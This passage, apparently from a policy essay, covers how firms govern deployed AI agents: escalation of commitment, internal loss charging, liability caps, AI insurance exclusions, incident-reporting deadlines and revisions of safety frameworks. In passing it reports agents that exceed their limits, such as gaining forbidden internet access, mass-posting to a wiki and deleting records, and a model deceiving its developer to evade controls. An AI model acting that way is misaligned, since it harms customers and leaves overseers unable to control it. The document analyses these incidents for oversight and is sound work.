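Without a stopping rule, 66.7% of the students who had launched the valve themselves continued with it, compared with 35.5% of those who took over from someone else. But when there was a rule and the product had only just missed it, 68.8% of the newcomers continued, and the benefit of a new decision-maker mostly disappeared. A firm that uses both a stopping rule and a new decision-maker could therefore get less from them than it expects.

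Another limitation is that managers may escalate their commitment even if they played no part in the first decision. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, found this in an experiment, where managers gave too much weight to their own early optimism and too little to the bad news that followed. A safety officer who has seen the same sales forecasts as the product team may share its optimism. It would be better to show that officer the incident record first and the business case later, or not at all.

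Dunegan's test in a working organisation gave only conditional support for changing the decision-maker, and none for reducing the risk that a project will fail. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a 2021 study of accountability as a failed replication of Simonson and Staw. This casts some doubt on judging managers by how they decide, though the study did not concern minimum targets. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that this kind of accountability needs time to work. If so, it would help a team that must decide within hours of an incident less than one that reviews an agent every quarter.

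### Charging incidents to the unit responsible

A unit that keeps an agent's revenue while another department pays for the agent's failures will run it too freely. The firm can correct this by charging every loss to the unit's budget, including losses that customers and outsiders bear. In the pause model, this would halve the incident rate the firm accepts.

Charging a unit for its incidents creates two difficulties. Simonson and Staw found that people escalated their commitment more when others would judge them on results, so a manager facing a large charge might keep the agent running in the hope of earning the money back. The unit also has a reason to blame users, since it would not pay for incidents classed as "user error". Someone outside the unit should therefore classify each incident, and managers should not be able to recover a charge by keeping the agent running.

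*Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?* argues that a reward for killing a product weakens the reward for making one succeed. A firm that offers bonuses for stopping must therefore either pay an even larger bonus for success or accept that some bad products will continue. Charging for losses as they happen avoids part of this problem, since a manager benefits as much from repairing the agent as from withdrawing it.

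### Liability and insurance

Courts and contracts can impose the same charge from outside the firm, but software contracts commonly cap what a seller owes, often at about a year's fees. If a customer pays $2.50 for each of 100,000 tasks a year, such a cap would be $250,000, and the customer would bear at least half of Agent B's $500,000 loss. The cap wouldn't affect a $100 loss, but few customers would sue over that amount. Contractual liability is therefore weakest for very small and very large losses. The cap doesn't apply to third parties harmed by the agent, but they have to discover the incident and prove who caused it.

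Insurers became more cautious about AI in 2026. In January Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If an insurer adds the broadest one to a general liability policy, the policy no longer covers injury or property damage arising from generative AI. The exclusion matters less for a deleted database, because the standard policy already does not treat electronic data as tangible property. For that loss, a company would have to rely on cyber insurance or professional cover for technology firms, where the terms vary. Some insurers, such as Munich Re, sell separate cover for AI that performs worse than its maker promised.

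Insurance covers only the more expensive recoverable failures. With a deductible of $250,000, a policy would pay half of Agent B's large loss and nothing towards any of the $100 losses. The policy could still act as a limit if the insurer required backups or raised the premium after a claim. But insurers have good reason to be wary, because a fault in a shared model can affect thousands of policyholders on the same day, and insurers can't spread that loss across customers in the usual way.

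### Reporting deadlines

A firm that must report an incident can't deal with it privately. Reporting makes damage to the firm's reputation more likely, which lowers the failure rate a rational firm will accept. However, current rules don't require firms to report most recoverable failures.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Recoverable failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | The serious ones |
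| The same code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The serious ones |
| California's 2025 act | Catastrophic harm, some deaths and injuries, some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Hardly any |
| EU data protection law | Loss, destruction or leak of personal data that puts people at risk | 72 hours | Yes, if personal data is involved |
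| OpenAI's promised standard | Misalignment incidents | Chosen by OpenAI | Possibly, but voluntary |

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes an event that the EU code does not clearly cover. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. Nobody suffered a measurable loss and there was no obvious security breach, so neither deadline plainly applied. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. Even when the code applies, the company reports to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. The code covers only signatories that develop the most advanced models, not a retailer or start-up that builds an agent on one of those models.

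California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrower still. If an agent destroys a company's records, the developer has to report it under the act only if someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk. State authorities can act without a report, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face breach.

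The older data protection rule covers more ordinary failures than either of the AI rules. Deleting or leaking a customer database can count as a breach. The company that controls the data has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and a supplier whose agent caused the breach must tell that company without undue delay. An agent that deletes source code or sends wrong refunds would usually fall outside this rule too.

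OpenAI has acknowledged the gap. After the wiki incident, it said it was "past time" to set standards for "when and how we share misalignment incidents" and promised a framework within weeks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard for revealing AI alignment*. A voluntary standard could cover small incidents that no law mentions. The Australian government, which waited from June to September to hear about the Medicare breach, would have benefited from one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is unlikely to help much with recoverable failures. It has a section on critical safety incidents and external reporting, but the risks it covers are cyber attacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI says the document focuses on specific regulatory obligations, so it is likely to have the same gaps as those obligations.

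Every deadline depends on when the firm becomes "aware". According to OpenAI's timeline of the events before the Hugging Face breach, an internal team saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the incident detected on 5 July did not recognize the significance of what the team had seen. If such an event were reportable, a five-day deadline would have expired in early June counting from the team's knowledge, but not until 10 July counting from the leaders'. A deadline limits a firm more if it starts when any employee records the event.

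Harsher penalties might not produce more reports. Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine industries and found that few serve both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. They suggest a separate system for each. American aviation shows that a regulator can learn about many minor events. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and one study estimated that its systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft.

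### Can a firm just rewrite its limits?

Firms can change the limits they set for themselves, and AI developers have done so. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises the original framework as limiting deployment or development according to a model's level of risk. OpenAI's April 2025 revision let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it said so publicly. The revision also dropped persuasion from the list of dangers the company tracked. Anthropic had promised to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with weaker terms, arguing that it would achieve little by stopping while others continued.

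Both companies' computing commitments grew enormously over those years, but so did competition, which they gave as the reason for the revisions. The revisions are evidence that limits change under commercial pressure, but they do not show that the size of the investment caused the change.

A firm may not even need to change the text. Nolan reports that in February 2026 outside experts accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. After the Hugging Face breach, several experts thought the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, but one noted that the definition was open to dispute because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels". A loss budget in dollars leaves less room for this kind of argument, although a firm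 can still dispute the size of a loss.

Written limits still have some value. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of a rule it had written when much less money was at stake. Outside rules can also restore what a firm removes from its own framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, but the document it wrote for regulators lists harmful manipulation as a risk. California's act requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days.

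Firms could apply the same idea to recoverable failures, which the act does not cover. A looser loss budget might take effect only after 90 days, and never while the agent is over its existing budget, so that managers could not escape a limit they had just broken by revising it. Contracts would bind a firm more tightly, because the other party must agree to any change. If a retailer's contract withdraws an agent's delete permission after any single loss above $25,000, the seller can't raise that figure alone after ordering another data centre.
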